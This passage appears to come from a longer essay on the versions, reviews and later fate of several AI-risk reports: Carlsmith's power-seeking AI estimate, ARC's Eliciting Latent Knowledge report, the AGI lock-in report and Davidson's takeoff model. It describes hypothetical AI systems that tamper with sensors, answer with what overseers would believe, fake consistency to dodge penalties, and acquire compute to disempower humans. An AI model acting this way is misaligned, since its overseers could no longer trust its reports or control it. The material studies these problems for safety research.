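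Carlsmith did announce the most important change, an increase in his overall estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent by May 2022. He added a dated note with the new figure to the introduction and another to the start of the section on probabilities. At the top of the document, he also added links to the arXiv version and to a video and slides of his March 2022 talk summarising the report for Harvard Effective Altruism.

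The first arXiv version, released in June 2022, was substantially the same report. It added an abstract and replaced many of the links with a full reference list. In the notes about the new estimate, it changed "draft" to "report". It also made small wording changes, such as replacing "unintentionally" with "involuntarily" in a warning about people being disempowered, in the last paragraph before the appendix. No note marks that change.

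A second arXiv version replaced the first in August 2024. It has no new overall estimate, and its abstract still gives 5 percent, followed by the May 2022 update.

In March 2023, Carlsmith announced a version less than half as long, which he had prepared for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection edited by Jacob Barrett, Hilary Greaves and David Thorstad. He explained that it was a new edit of the argument for a different audience, and linked to the longer report. The arXiv paper remained the formal version of the full report.

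The two estimates appear in these places:

| Form | Date | About 5% | Over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Doc | April 2021, with notes from May 2022 | Introduction, final calculation and appendix | Notes in the introduction and at the start of the probabilities section |
| arXiv paper | June 2022; revised August 2024 | Abstract and final calculation | Abstract and a note at the start of the probabilities section |
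| Shorter version for the Oxford book | March 2023 | – | Conclusion |

Someone who reads the whole Google Doc and nothing else will therefore learn that the estimate went up. They will also find two "current" estimates in the same paragraph of the introduction, because Carlsmith left the original sentence in place and added the new figure in brackets after it. Someone who jumps to the final calculation can easily miss the change, because the note about it is a few pages earlier, at the start of that section, and neither the calculation nor the appendix repeats it.

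Readers can't tell why Carlsmith's estimate rose, because he didn't revise the six probabilities, which still multiply to 5 percent. Doubling the probability of alignment difficulty from 40 to 80 percent would be enough to reach 10 percent, and would mean that he had changed his mind about one technical problem. Raising timelines and high-impact failures from 65 to 77 percent each, and alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40 to 48 percent each, would also be enough, but would mean that he had become slightly more pessimistic about most of the premises. The arXiv paper also keeps the old probabilities and adds only the new total.

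Still, the update was much easier to find than Cotra's, whose new median appeared in a separate forum post.

### Signed reviews

Open Philanthropy also asked outsiders to review the draft, using a standard questionnaire that asked for general comments and a probability for each premise. It told reviewers who wanted to comment on particular passages to make their own copy of the report, put their name on it and send it in. This kept the public document uncluttered, but left the detailed comments in separate copies that other readers might never see.

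In a forum post of 16 December 2021, *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2021) linked to the reviews that reviewers had agreed to make public and added replies to some of them in blue. The post eventually listed twelve reviewers, two of them anonymous. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format. Unlike the report, the post opens with a list of its later additions and their dates.

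The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. The lowest came from Thorstad, a philosopher who later co-edited the Oxford collection. He put the probability of alignment difficulty at 0.1 percent and that of disempowerment at 0.5 percent. The highest came from Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit.

In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Leopold Aschenbrenner put the risk at about 0.5 percent. He described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, and mainly disagreed with Carlsmith about what would happen after an AI system started causing trouble. He argued that human society is already full of powerful agents with bad objectives, such as China and Amazon, and that competition keeps them in check. A misaligned AI system would likewise face rival systems, specialised cyber-defence programs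 and national armies.

Carlsmith replied that humans could lose power without any single system taking over. Humans compete with one another too, but chimpanzees are powerless beside humans as a whole. He imagined a group of evenly matched AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold one another in check indefinitely while people could no longer compete with any of them.

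Aschenbrenner also thought it implausible that many different AI systems would all fail in the same way. Carlsmith replied that they obviously could if nobody had discovered how to build an aligned APS system, because every APS system anyone built would then be misaligned. Aschenbrenner suggested that the US Navy could block shipments of computer chips to a rogue system. Carlsmith answered that running a trained system takes far less computation than training it, and that the system might hide, buy computing power or persuade people to provide it.

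Aschenbrenner's argument relied on narrow AI tools to defend people against APS systems. Carlsmith thought that planning and strategic awareness would probably give APS systems an advantage over such tools. Finding out whether they do could settle part of the dispute, and Carlsmith said it would be a big source of comfort if they didn't.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reached a similar total, 0.4 percent, from different estimates. He gave only 15 percent to alignment difficulty because he thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. His copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* is also a public Google Doc.

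In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares called Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate "much too low". He also rejected the argument's six-step structure and used three steps instead, with probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent. He expected governments and companies to respond so badly that they could fail to solve even a fairly easy alignment problem. Carlsmith replied that he gave some weight to alignment being easy enough to succeed despite this, for example because AI systems might do what they are trained to do.

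| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to only 44 percent. He shared the worry about the multiple-stage fallacy, and his overall estimate didn't have to equal the product. Aschenbrenner's middle three numbers are the same as Carlsmith's, and four of the twelve reviewers gave Carlsmith's figure of 80 percent for incentives. These reviewers may have agreed with him, but they had just read a report containing his answers, so the matches are weak evidence that he was right.

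Carlsmith's public spreadsheet of these results still lists his April 2021 estimate of 5 percent "for reference" alongside his reviewers' estimates.

### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later collected the largest group of reviews. It asked 21 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to read the report and answer nearly the same questions. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. In the final round, in May 2023, the group's median estimate of the overall risk was 1 percent.

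The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, with medians of 80 percent for timelines, 90 percent for incentives and 58 percent for alignment difficulty. They gave only 25 percent to high-impact failures, but their first four medians still multiply to about 10 percent, not far below Carlsmith's 14. So the two sides roughly agreed on the chance that misaligned AI would do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, but disagreed about what would follow. The superforecasters gave 5 percent to disempowerment, compared with Carlsmith's 40, and 40 percent to catastrophe, compared with his 95.

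The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2 percent, a fifth of the overall risk they gave. The two figures can differ because the product of a group's median answers doesn't generally equal its median overall estimate. Quoting "the superforecasters' estimate" from this exercise is therefore ambiguous without specifying which figure is meant.

Carlsmith published the results in October 2023 and said he had moved only somewhat towards them. The written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, where they have less of a track record. He was particularly reluctant to defer to them on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which he considered largely a question of ethics. But he accepted that their lower numbers should make him somewhat less confident that the risk was serious, since numbers higher than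 his would have made him more confident.

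## The Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge (2021)

Carlsmith had worried that a dangerous AI system might look good enough to use. In December 2021, eight months after his draft came out, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a Google Doc about a technical problem that would make such a system hard to spot. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train an AI system to report what it knows, including facts the developers can't check. They called this problem ELK. Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors draft, still worked at Open Philanthropy and collaborated extensively on the writing.

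### The diamond in the SmartVault

The main example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. It has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes a camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would show afterwards. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

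A video of a safe diamond doesn't prove that the diamond is safe. Some sequence of actions might swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond in place. The video would look normal, and the actions would be too complicated for anyone to follow. The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough system might fool those too.

To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. In that sense it "knows" about the theft. The proposed solution is to attach a second output, called the reporter, to the same calculations and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

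The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases that people understand. A weak AI operates the vault, and any tampering is clumsy enough for people to notice. People label the right answers, and the developers hope that the reporter will keep answering honestly when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

But two very different reporters would get perfect scores in this training. One is the direct translator, which translates the predictor's model of the world into human terms. The other is the human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

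| Situation | In training? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and people can tell | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hides the theft perfectly | No | No | Yes |

More training data of the first two kinds wouldn't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. If the data contained mistakes, the human simulator would score higher because it would copy them.

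Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, uses a chatbot to illustrate the problem. A person asks the chatbot whether it is now completely honest, and it says yes. The person then asks for a superintelligent insight, and it says that their outgroup causes all problems. Both answers are what the person was most likely to believe.

### A round of builder and breaker

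Christiano and colleagues studied the problem through a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that method might fail. The builder then describes the reporter they hope to get in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. If the builder can't show that the breaker's story is implausible, the builder needs a new strategy.

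For most of the game, the breaker assumes that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of facts, with arrows showing how they depend on each other and probabilities attached to each. The two networks can divide up the world differently. A person's network might have one entry for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country", while the predictor's has a separate entry for the contents of each point in space. The direct translator would search the points for the diamond and pick the matching human value.

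After the first strategy fails, the builder suggests having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the answers. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives a wrong answer in training, so the strategy defeats the original human simulator.

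The breaker responds with a better simulator, which checks all hundred vulnerabilities. It catches every trick that a human operator could devise, as long as the predictor has caught it too, and gets a perfect score. Later the vault's AI finds an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. The simulator misses it because it only checks for tricks a human could devise. A direct translator would have reported the attack, so the breaker wins the round.

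The builder next proposes using AI assistants to teach people more about the world. The breaker answers that ordinary training may acquire some kinds of knowledge much more efficiently than science does. For example, a model that predicts how a protein folds may cost far less to train than one that can also explain why. A solution to ELK has to be affordable, or developers would have a reason to build the dangerous system anyway, and the assistants might never catch up with it.

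Finally, the builder suggests searching for the Bayes net that would help people predict best and having them adopt it. But that network might have no entry for "diamond" or "robber", and people who adopted it would no longer know how to answer the question. Christiano and colleagues called the problem of matching people's picture of the world with the AI's "ontology identification", and most of the rest of the report is about it. They were unsure whether it made up 50 percent or 5 percent of what remained of ELK.

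### Why one failure is enough

The authors acknowledged that no real model would reason entirely with a Bayes net. But they wanted a strategy that works however the predictor reasons, so they rejected any strategy that had even one possible failure. They feared that a method that worked for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also thought that researchers could test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

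A later reviewer on LessWrong found this strange, and thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they would reduce the chance of disaster. A strategy that fails only with a very unusual predictor scores zero in the game, but could still be worth using.

The report partly accommodates this view in an appendix on what its authors would do if someone gave them a powerful AI with little warning. They would train many reporters with different data and methods, without requiring any of them to pass the worst-case test, and would treat an action as suspect if any one of them reported tampering.

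### Penalising the wrong reporter

Better data doesn't separate the two reporters, so the builder turns to penalties based on how a reporter works. Each penalty gives the direct translator an advantage, but the breaker finds a way around it.

| Penalise reporters that | Why the direct translator might win | How the human simulator might still win |
|---|---|---|
| are complex | A translator needs only a dictionary, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | The dictionary gets longer as the predictor grows, and the model of human reasoning doesn't |
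| take a long time to run | A translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached | With a huge predictor, looking them up could take longer than simulating a person |
| rely on late stages of the predictor's calculation | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the final video | A simulator can stop early, once it is clear what people will believe |
| work with many different predictors | A dictionary fits one predictor, while a simulator needs only the video | A simulator can check which predictor it has, and give nonsense answers with any other |
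| give answers that don't fit together | Honest answers come from one consistent picture of the world | A simulator might learn to fake consistency |

The authors worked through the first of these in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. People in this imaginary world see only rough counts of cells, and think in terms of objects that move or flicker. A translator has to store every cell in an object's pattern, so doubling the pattern's size doubles the information stored. A simulator needs only a description of how the object behaves, which grows more slowly than the pattern. For large enough objects, the simulator may therefore be simpler than the translator.

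The consistency penalty came with a numerical example. Suppose an innocent-looking step in the vault's plans leads to hidden tampering 49 percent of the time, but people think it does so only 1 percent of the time. The vault also has a 1 percent chance of actually stopping the thief, so the camera will show a safe diamond in about half of all cases.

A direct translator would report tampering in 49 percent of cases and a safe diamond in 1 percent, and the two reports would be independent. A human simulator reasons like a person who sees a safe-looking diamond half the time and thinks it equally likely that the diamond is really safe or that someone has tampered with the sensors. It would report tampering in about 25 percent of cases and a safe diamond in another 25 percent, but almost never both together. If these reports were independent, they would occur together in about 6 percent of cases.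 An overseer could check for this gap and penalise it.

A more sophisticated simulator could work out which patterns the overseer looks for and adjust its answers to hide them. The authors suspected that such cheating was always possible, but called their argument "very far from watertight", so they hadn't ruled out this penalty or the one on running time. They were hopeful overall, because they had at first thought the core of the problem was finding any measure at all that favours the direct translator, and several of their penalties now did so in simple cases.

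### A publication that was still preliminary

ARC announced the report in a post on 14 December 2021, according to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject. The post, about a page long, described the problem in a few sentences and mentioned that ARC was hiring. ARC also offered to answer questions throughout December, "no matter how basic or confused", so that readers could learn to do the research themselves.

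Cotra had released the biological anchors draft fifteen months earlier with a request not to spread it widely, but ARC wanted as many people as possible to read its report and try to solve the problem. The report also had fewer numbers that readers could take out of context. Misquoting its example about a diamond would be unlikely to do much harm, whereas misquoting a forecast date can mislead a lot of people.

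The documents differed more in their labels than in how settled the work was. The heading of ARC's document lists a date, three authors and an organisation, but does not call the document a draft. Further in, the authors call the report "very preliminary", warn that one appendix may be hard to follow, and hope to explain their views better later. They also call it a "post", a "report" and an "article" at different points.

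The label does affect whether readers should expect a revision. Somebody who cites a draft knows that a better text may replace it. ARC's authors promised more detail "in future publications", which suggests that they would put new ideas in new documents and leave this one mostly unchanged. A reader could reasonably cite it as finished, although the authors could still edit the Google Doc.

### The forum thread and the reviews

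On its web page for the report, ARC directed commenters to LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The LessWrong post has 90 comments, compared with 56 on Cotra's. Many later exchanges happened under separate posts. On 31 December, the last day of the question period, Christiano published *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, and over the next few years other people wrote dozens of posts with proposals, summaries and criticisms.

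Three readers reviewed the release post as part of LessWrong's retrospective on older posts. One had entered ARC's contest shortly after moving to Berkeley, and remembered weekend retreats about ELK and people trading training strategies over lunch and dinner in early 2022. This reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had worked on the problem, and quite plausibly more than 500. Working on it gave many junior researchers a first chance to find out whether they were suited to theoretical work.

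The same reviewer thought the report needed more context. People kept asking whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, where the predictor would come from, and whether the reporter would have to be superintelligent too. Christiano later answered some of these questions in forum comments, including in a thread another user started in December 2022, a year after the release. Readers who had only the Google Doc would not have seen these answers unless they knew to look on the forum.

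Another reviewer called the report thorough and well crafted but admitted giving up after the first few pages. The third considered it one of the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community, partly because it got so many people to work on the same thing at once.

### The prize contest

On 3 January 2022, the Alignment Research Center announced a contest in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. It offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle every counterexample described so far, forcing the breaker in the game to come up with a new one. The deadline was 15 February.

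Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, encouraging people to enter. He pointed out that entrants only had to make one move in a game, with several examples to learn from, rather than solve an overwhelming research problem. The field was also young enough that they needed little background.

The contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, attracted 152 comments on LessWrong, more than the report did. One commenter posted some short proposals that ARC had already judged existing counterexamples defeated, so that ARC could explain why. The first proposal responded to a passage on "page 34 of the ELK gdoc", a reference that could easily break, like the page numbers cited under Cotra's post.

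The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that it had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

ELK remained an open problem despite these totals, since a proposal could win a prize by surviving all the old counterexamples even if a new one defeated it. No prize was above $20,000, although ARC had offered up to $50,000. ARC promised to release summaries of the proposals and the counterexamples to them, and it published its results on 9 March. One group of proposals would have used the reporter to design interventions on the predictor.

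The Google Doc doesn't mention the contest, its results or the new counterexamples, although entrants had tested the report's ideas harder than any reviewer had. It describes the research only as of December 2021.

### What the footnotes reveal about earlier versions

The document has no list of changes and outsiders can't open its version history, but a few passages show that the text was once different. According to footnote 80, "an earlier version of this report" covered a much broader range of examples, including deduction in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), but the authors found that none of these examples changed their overall view. According to footnote 112, they considered the title "narrow ontology identification" but dropped it after talking to other researchers, including some at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

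Some cross-references also appear to be left over from an earlier draft. One footnote refers readers to a "section" on combining penalties with another training method, but that discussion is in an appendix. The authors may have moved it there or used the wrong word.

Footnote 76 of the report, which is about stopping an AI from manipulating the people who judge its plans, ends mid-sentence. Christiano and colleagues identify their idea as a special case of one that Tom Everitt proposed in 2018, and the footnote stops after the words "a proposal designed". It stops at the same place on page 71 of a PDF export from October 2025 and in the web version from May 2026, so the gap isn't a display error in just one version.

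The sample code also contains a small error, which was still there in May 2026. In the Game of Life example, the function meant to reason like a human starts from the predictor's beliefs about the world, even though the lines just above it define a separate set of human beliefs. The surrounding explanation makes the intention clear, and the error doesn't affect the argument.

An outside reader can infer that a longer or at least broader version existed, roughly what it contained, and what the report was nearly called, but not when the authors cut the examples. The earlier version was probably a private draft, since authors often trim a text before releasing it, but the footnote would read the same if the longer version had been public for a week. It is also unclear whether footnote 76 ever had an ending. Carlsmith's document has dated notes about his new estimate, but this report has no dated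 notes.

The uncorrected errors are weak evidence that ARC has mostly left the text alone, since someone revising it carefully would probably have fixed them. Checking whether a particular sentence was there in 2021 would still require a copy from that time.

### The hope for 2022

In the introduction, the authors were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make "significant progress", either toward solving ELK or toward understanding what makes it so difficult. Later, they note that they disagreed about the odds and give more precise estimates from Christiano. He put perhaps a 50 percent chance on ELK being solvable in the worst case, and a 25 percent chance on major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture. The two passages are compatible if "significant" is a lower bar than "major", but someone who read only the introduction would be more hopeful.

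Nobody had solved the worst-case problem by the end of 2022. That November, ARC released a paper on a new line of attack, "formalizing the presumption of independence". The presumption is roughly the habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC described formalizing it as an open problem central to its approach to ELK. Between late November and the end of December, Christiano also published four posts related to ELK, including one on whether people can efficiently explain a model's behaviour and another on whether they can efficiently tell different mechanisms apart.

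This work grew out of the idea in the report that most excited its authors, which was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's picture of the world is, while a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that people would accept. In 2021 the authors admitted that they couldn't define a "reason", but a year later they were trying to define it.

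Whether this counts as significant progress depends on how much one values finding a better question. ARC seems to have met the weaker version of its hope, because it had a clearer idea of what it was missing, but not the stronger one. The new direction was also difficult. In spring 2025, David Matolcsi published three LessWrong posts on obstacles in ARC's agenda, including one about finding explanations. The Google Doc still has the original sentence about the end of 2022, without a note about the outcome.

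### The impossibility theorem of 2026

The report doesn't formally define knowledge. It gives informal signs that a model knows something, for example that the model's predictions would be worse if the fact were otherwise, and leaves the final decision to human judgement. The Alignment Research Center didn't expect a formal definition of the problem until somebody solved it.

An impossibility result came four and a half years after the report, before any solution. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) described the world as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects that also includes an AI system's decisions and the reward it gets for them. The system has its own version of the network, which represents its beliefs and may be wrong.

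With these two networks, the authors could separate truth from honesty. Suppose that somebody asks for the value of a variable Y. The answer y is truthful if Y really is y. It is honest if y is the value that the system considers most likely given what it can observe, so that for every alternative value y′:

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations)

The probabilities here come from the system's own beliefs, so an honest answer can be false. For example, a football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99 percent record, and repeats one of the linesman's rare mistakes, is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a system that is capable enough and observes enough to work out the answer. This makes rewarding true answers look like a good way to get honest ones.

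Solving ELK then means finding a training strategy that produces a system that is both honest and "robustly capable", meaning that it acts optimally under every change in conditions. The developers can base rewards only on variables they observe.

The main theorem covers cases where the people or programs that evaluate the answers make no mistakes in training but would make one in some situation outside it. For example, a system might learn to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels, which are all right because the training examples are easy enough. Predicting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would think both earn the maximum reward. The two predictions differ only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. If the training strategy does not favor one system over another that performs equally well, it may produce either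 one. Friedl and colleagues called the bad system, which predicts what the engineer would think, an evaluation simulator. It is a more general form of the human simulator.

So no strategy of this kind can guarantee honesty. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it shows only that such a strategy might fail, and it covers only strategies that are indifferent between equally capable systems. Christiano and colleagues had designed their penalties to remove that indifference, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside a model instead of judging its behaviour. In effect, it proves the difficulty that the 2021 report started from, and supports the report's conclusion that better feedback alone won't be enough.

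A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, every robustly capable system will be an evaluation simulator. The theorem applies only to systems that earn the maximum possible reward, so it doesn't cover a system that gives up a little reward by refusing to copy a few wrong labels. The 2021 authors had that sort of system in mind when they thought that a strong enough preference for the direct translator could outweigh a small number of errors.

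Friedl and colleagues also assumed that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This made the definitions possible, but it set aside ontology identification, the problem that takes up most of the original report. They acknowledged that even defining an honest answer may be hard without this assumption, and they offered no solution to ELK. Their coauthor Tom Everitt made the earlier proposal that the unfinished footnote discusses.

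Friedl and colleagues pointed out in a footnote that the report never specified whose latent variables it meant. A variable is latent for somebody who can't observe it directly, and an AI system and its developers may observe different things. Neptune was latent for all the astronomers who had inferred its position from the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. In other cases, both sides have the same data, as when a drone and its operator both receive a laser scan that only the drone can interpret. Friedl and colleagues took "latent" to mean latent for whoever is asking the question, since all the difficulties in the report arise when the developers can't see the answer.

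## Reports on permanent lock-in and takeoff speed (2022–2023)

Unlike ARC's report, the last two of the five reports received formal versions, at least in part. *AGI and Lock-in* is about whether AGI could fix a society's values for millions of years, and Tom Davidson's report is about how abruptly AGI might arrive.

### How a society's values could last for millions of years

The idea of lock-in was already in circulation, but no in-depth technical report supported it, only some informal notes that the physicist Jess Riedel had made while working at Open Philanthropy. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his series of essays on why this century may matter so much, and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

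Lukas Finnveden was the lead author of the 2022 report and did most of the work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. The report was based partly on an unfinished one by Riedel, and Carl Shulman contributed many of the ideas.

Finnveden and colleagues defined lock-in as a drop in uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future, after which far fewer outcomes have a real chance. Human extinction is one example. They were especially concerned with the lock-in of values, where the people or systems in power could end up choosing from a much smaller set of values than before. They argued that AGI would make it technologically feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

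The first step is to preserve the goal. A written constitution can last a long time, but it doesn't settle cases its writers never imagined. With AGI, people could store entire minds, either copies of human brains running on computers or AI systems designed for the purpose, and ask them about new cases.

Digital copies can also stay exact. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of some data, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a year. If the computer compares them every year and corrects any copy that differs from the other two, the data is lost only if at least two copies go wrong in the same year, a chance of about 3 in a million. More copies lower that chance further. If the copies are also kept in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort could destroy them all.

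The second step is to keep acting on the goal. Institutions today have to delegate to people, who have desires of their own, but AI systems could do every task a future institution needs. This depends on solving the alignment problem, which the authors thought feasible with enough time and effort. They thought misaligned AI would probably rule the world if the problem went unsolved and developers kept building more capable systems.

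Even an aligned system's values might drift as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggested resetting systems often, having other systems supervise them, and starting a fresh copy with the original values for any hard decision. Many copies with slightly different backgrounds could also vote. However, voting removes only random drift. If the same discovery pushes every copy in the same direction, the majority will drift too.

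In that case the institution could redesign its systems or keep them away from whatever changed their minds. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy or halt technological progress. But if it halted progress too early, it might never leave Earth, which the expanding Sun will make uninhabitable in a few billion years.

The last step is for the institution to survive. The authors assumed that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Natural disasters could threaten civilisation everywhere mainly by throwing up enough dust to block the Sun for a few years, and AI systems with other sources of energy could keep running during that time. Loyal AI systems would far outnumber any opponents and could watch them closely enough to stop them building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or settling in space. The remaining threats would be alien civilisations and the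 eventual end of usable resources.

The argument that the institution could last millions of years depends heavily on the assumption of dominance. The argument starts after most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up, and getting that agreement is arguably the hardest part. The authors were open about this. They argued that lock-in is possible, and only briefly discussed whether anyone would want it. They also thought values might stabilise without such an effort, for example if technology had matured, people no longer died of old age and AI systems could pursue any goal equally well.

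They conceded that philosophy could undermine even the claim about feasibility. If every institution that keeps thinking about ethics eventually reaches similar conclusions, only institutions that refuse to think about ethics could lock in a wide variety of values.

### Where the lock-in report is now

The release post on the Effective Altruism Forum reproduced the report's six-page summary and pointed readers to the 40-page main document. One commenter, Lizka, praised the authors for being careful about what they weren't claiming, but wanted a summary that was easier to skim, and wrote one.

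The report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman is available as a page on Forethought's website and as a PDF on Finnveden's Substack newsletter. The PDF has a longer title, *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, so two papers could cite the same report under different titles.

The summary on Forethought's site is almost word for word the one in the forum post. The opening no longer mentions "the linked document", and "technological maturity" now has a footnote, but the argument and the time spans are the same.

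This is good evidence that the central claims haven't changed, but the 40 pages supporting them may have. The post is also an imperfect record of October 2022, because somebody has since changed its link. Forethought's page goes straight from the release date and authors to the abstract, with no note about the earlier Google Doc or any revisions.

### Davidson's question: from 20 percent to 100 percent

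Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built on Cotra's estimate of when transformative AI might arrive. He estimated the time between when AI could readily automate 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the economy and when it could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year.

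The 20 percent starting point is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought 5 percent was too low, because AI could reach it through a few one-off successes such as driving, and 50 percent too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then. People earn about half of the world's $100 trillion annual output, so automating 20 percent of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

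Both milestones concern what AI could do, and actual use might lag. If AI is aligned, Davidson expected about three years between the two milestones but about ten years for companies to go from using AI in 20 percent of tasks to using it in over 95 percent. Regulation, caution and resistance from workers would slow them down. Misaligned AI could have a much more sudden impact, because it might force its way past those obstacles.

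The basic calculation is a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" it takes to train AI that can do everything than to train AI that can do 20 percent. Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms:

Effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms become twice as efficient, a training run with the same hardware and budget has twice the effective compute. The speed is how fast effective compute grows for the world's largest training run.

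### The gap

Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, 20 percent automation would take 10^32 FLOP and full automation would take 10^36, or 10,000 times as much. He thought any ratio from 10 to 100 million was plausible because the evidence was weak and conflicting.

| Evidence | Implied gap |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as training its predecessor, GPT-2, and crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size | About 100,000 times |
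| A 10 percent bigger human brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, so a brain ten times bigger might add 120 | About 100 times |
| Companies find it hard to automate only part of a job, so AI that can easily do part of it may be nearly able to do all of it | Smaller than otherwise |
| Short-horizon training might be enough for the first 20 percent of tasks but not for the rest | Over 100,000 times |

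The IQ comparison looks the weakest because it treats intelligence as a single scale, when a computer can be far better than people at one task and useless at another. Davidson made this criticism himself, and it was his main reason for thinking the gap could be large. AI might use its speed and memory to automate a fifth of the economy and still be a long way from automating the rest.

The web version also contains an arithmetic error. Davidson noted that the gap can't exceed the distance from the largest existing training run, which he put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to the 10^36 FLOP needed for AGI. He gave this distance as 7.5 factors of ten, but it is about 11.5. His next step, narrowing the limit to nine factors of ten, makes sense only with the correct figure. His best guess of four factors of ten for the gap doesn't depend on this limit.

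### Feedback from automated research

To estimate takeoff speed, Davidson used an economic model in which research gets harder as a field advances, so faster progress requires faster growth in research effort. Past data suggested that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had doubled FLOP per dollar about five times. For software, the figure was about 1.25. He assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6 percent of tasks, and that spending would then grow much faster. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run would also triple every year until it reached a limit.

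AI would then start to speed up its own development. When AI takes over a fraction x of research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the rest, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). It can rise further because there may be far more AI workers than there were people, but the tasks AI can't do will hold things up. With Davidson's guess about how much they would, the upper limit is:

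Largest increase in output = 1/(1 − x)³

Automating half of the tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. More research increases effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks, which raises output further.

Davidson reached the headline figure in stages:

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple model, without AI automating research or the economy | 8 years |
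| Full model, still without that automation | 12 years |
| Full model with automation and best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

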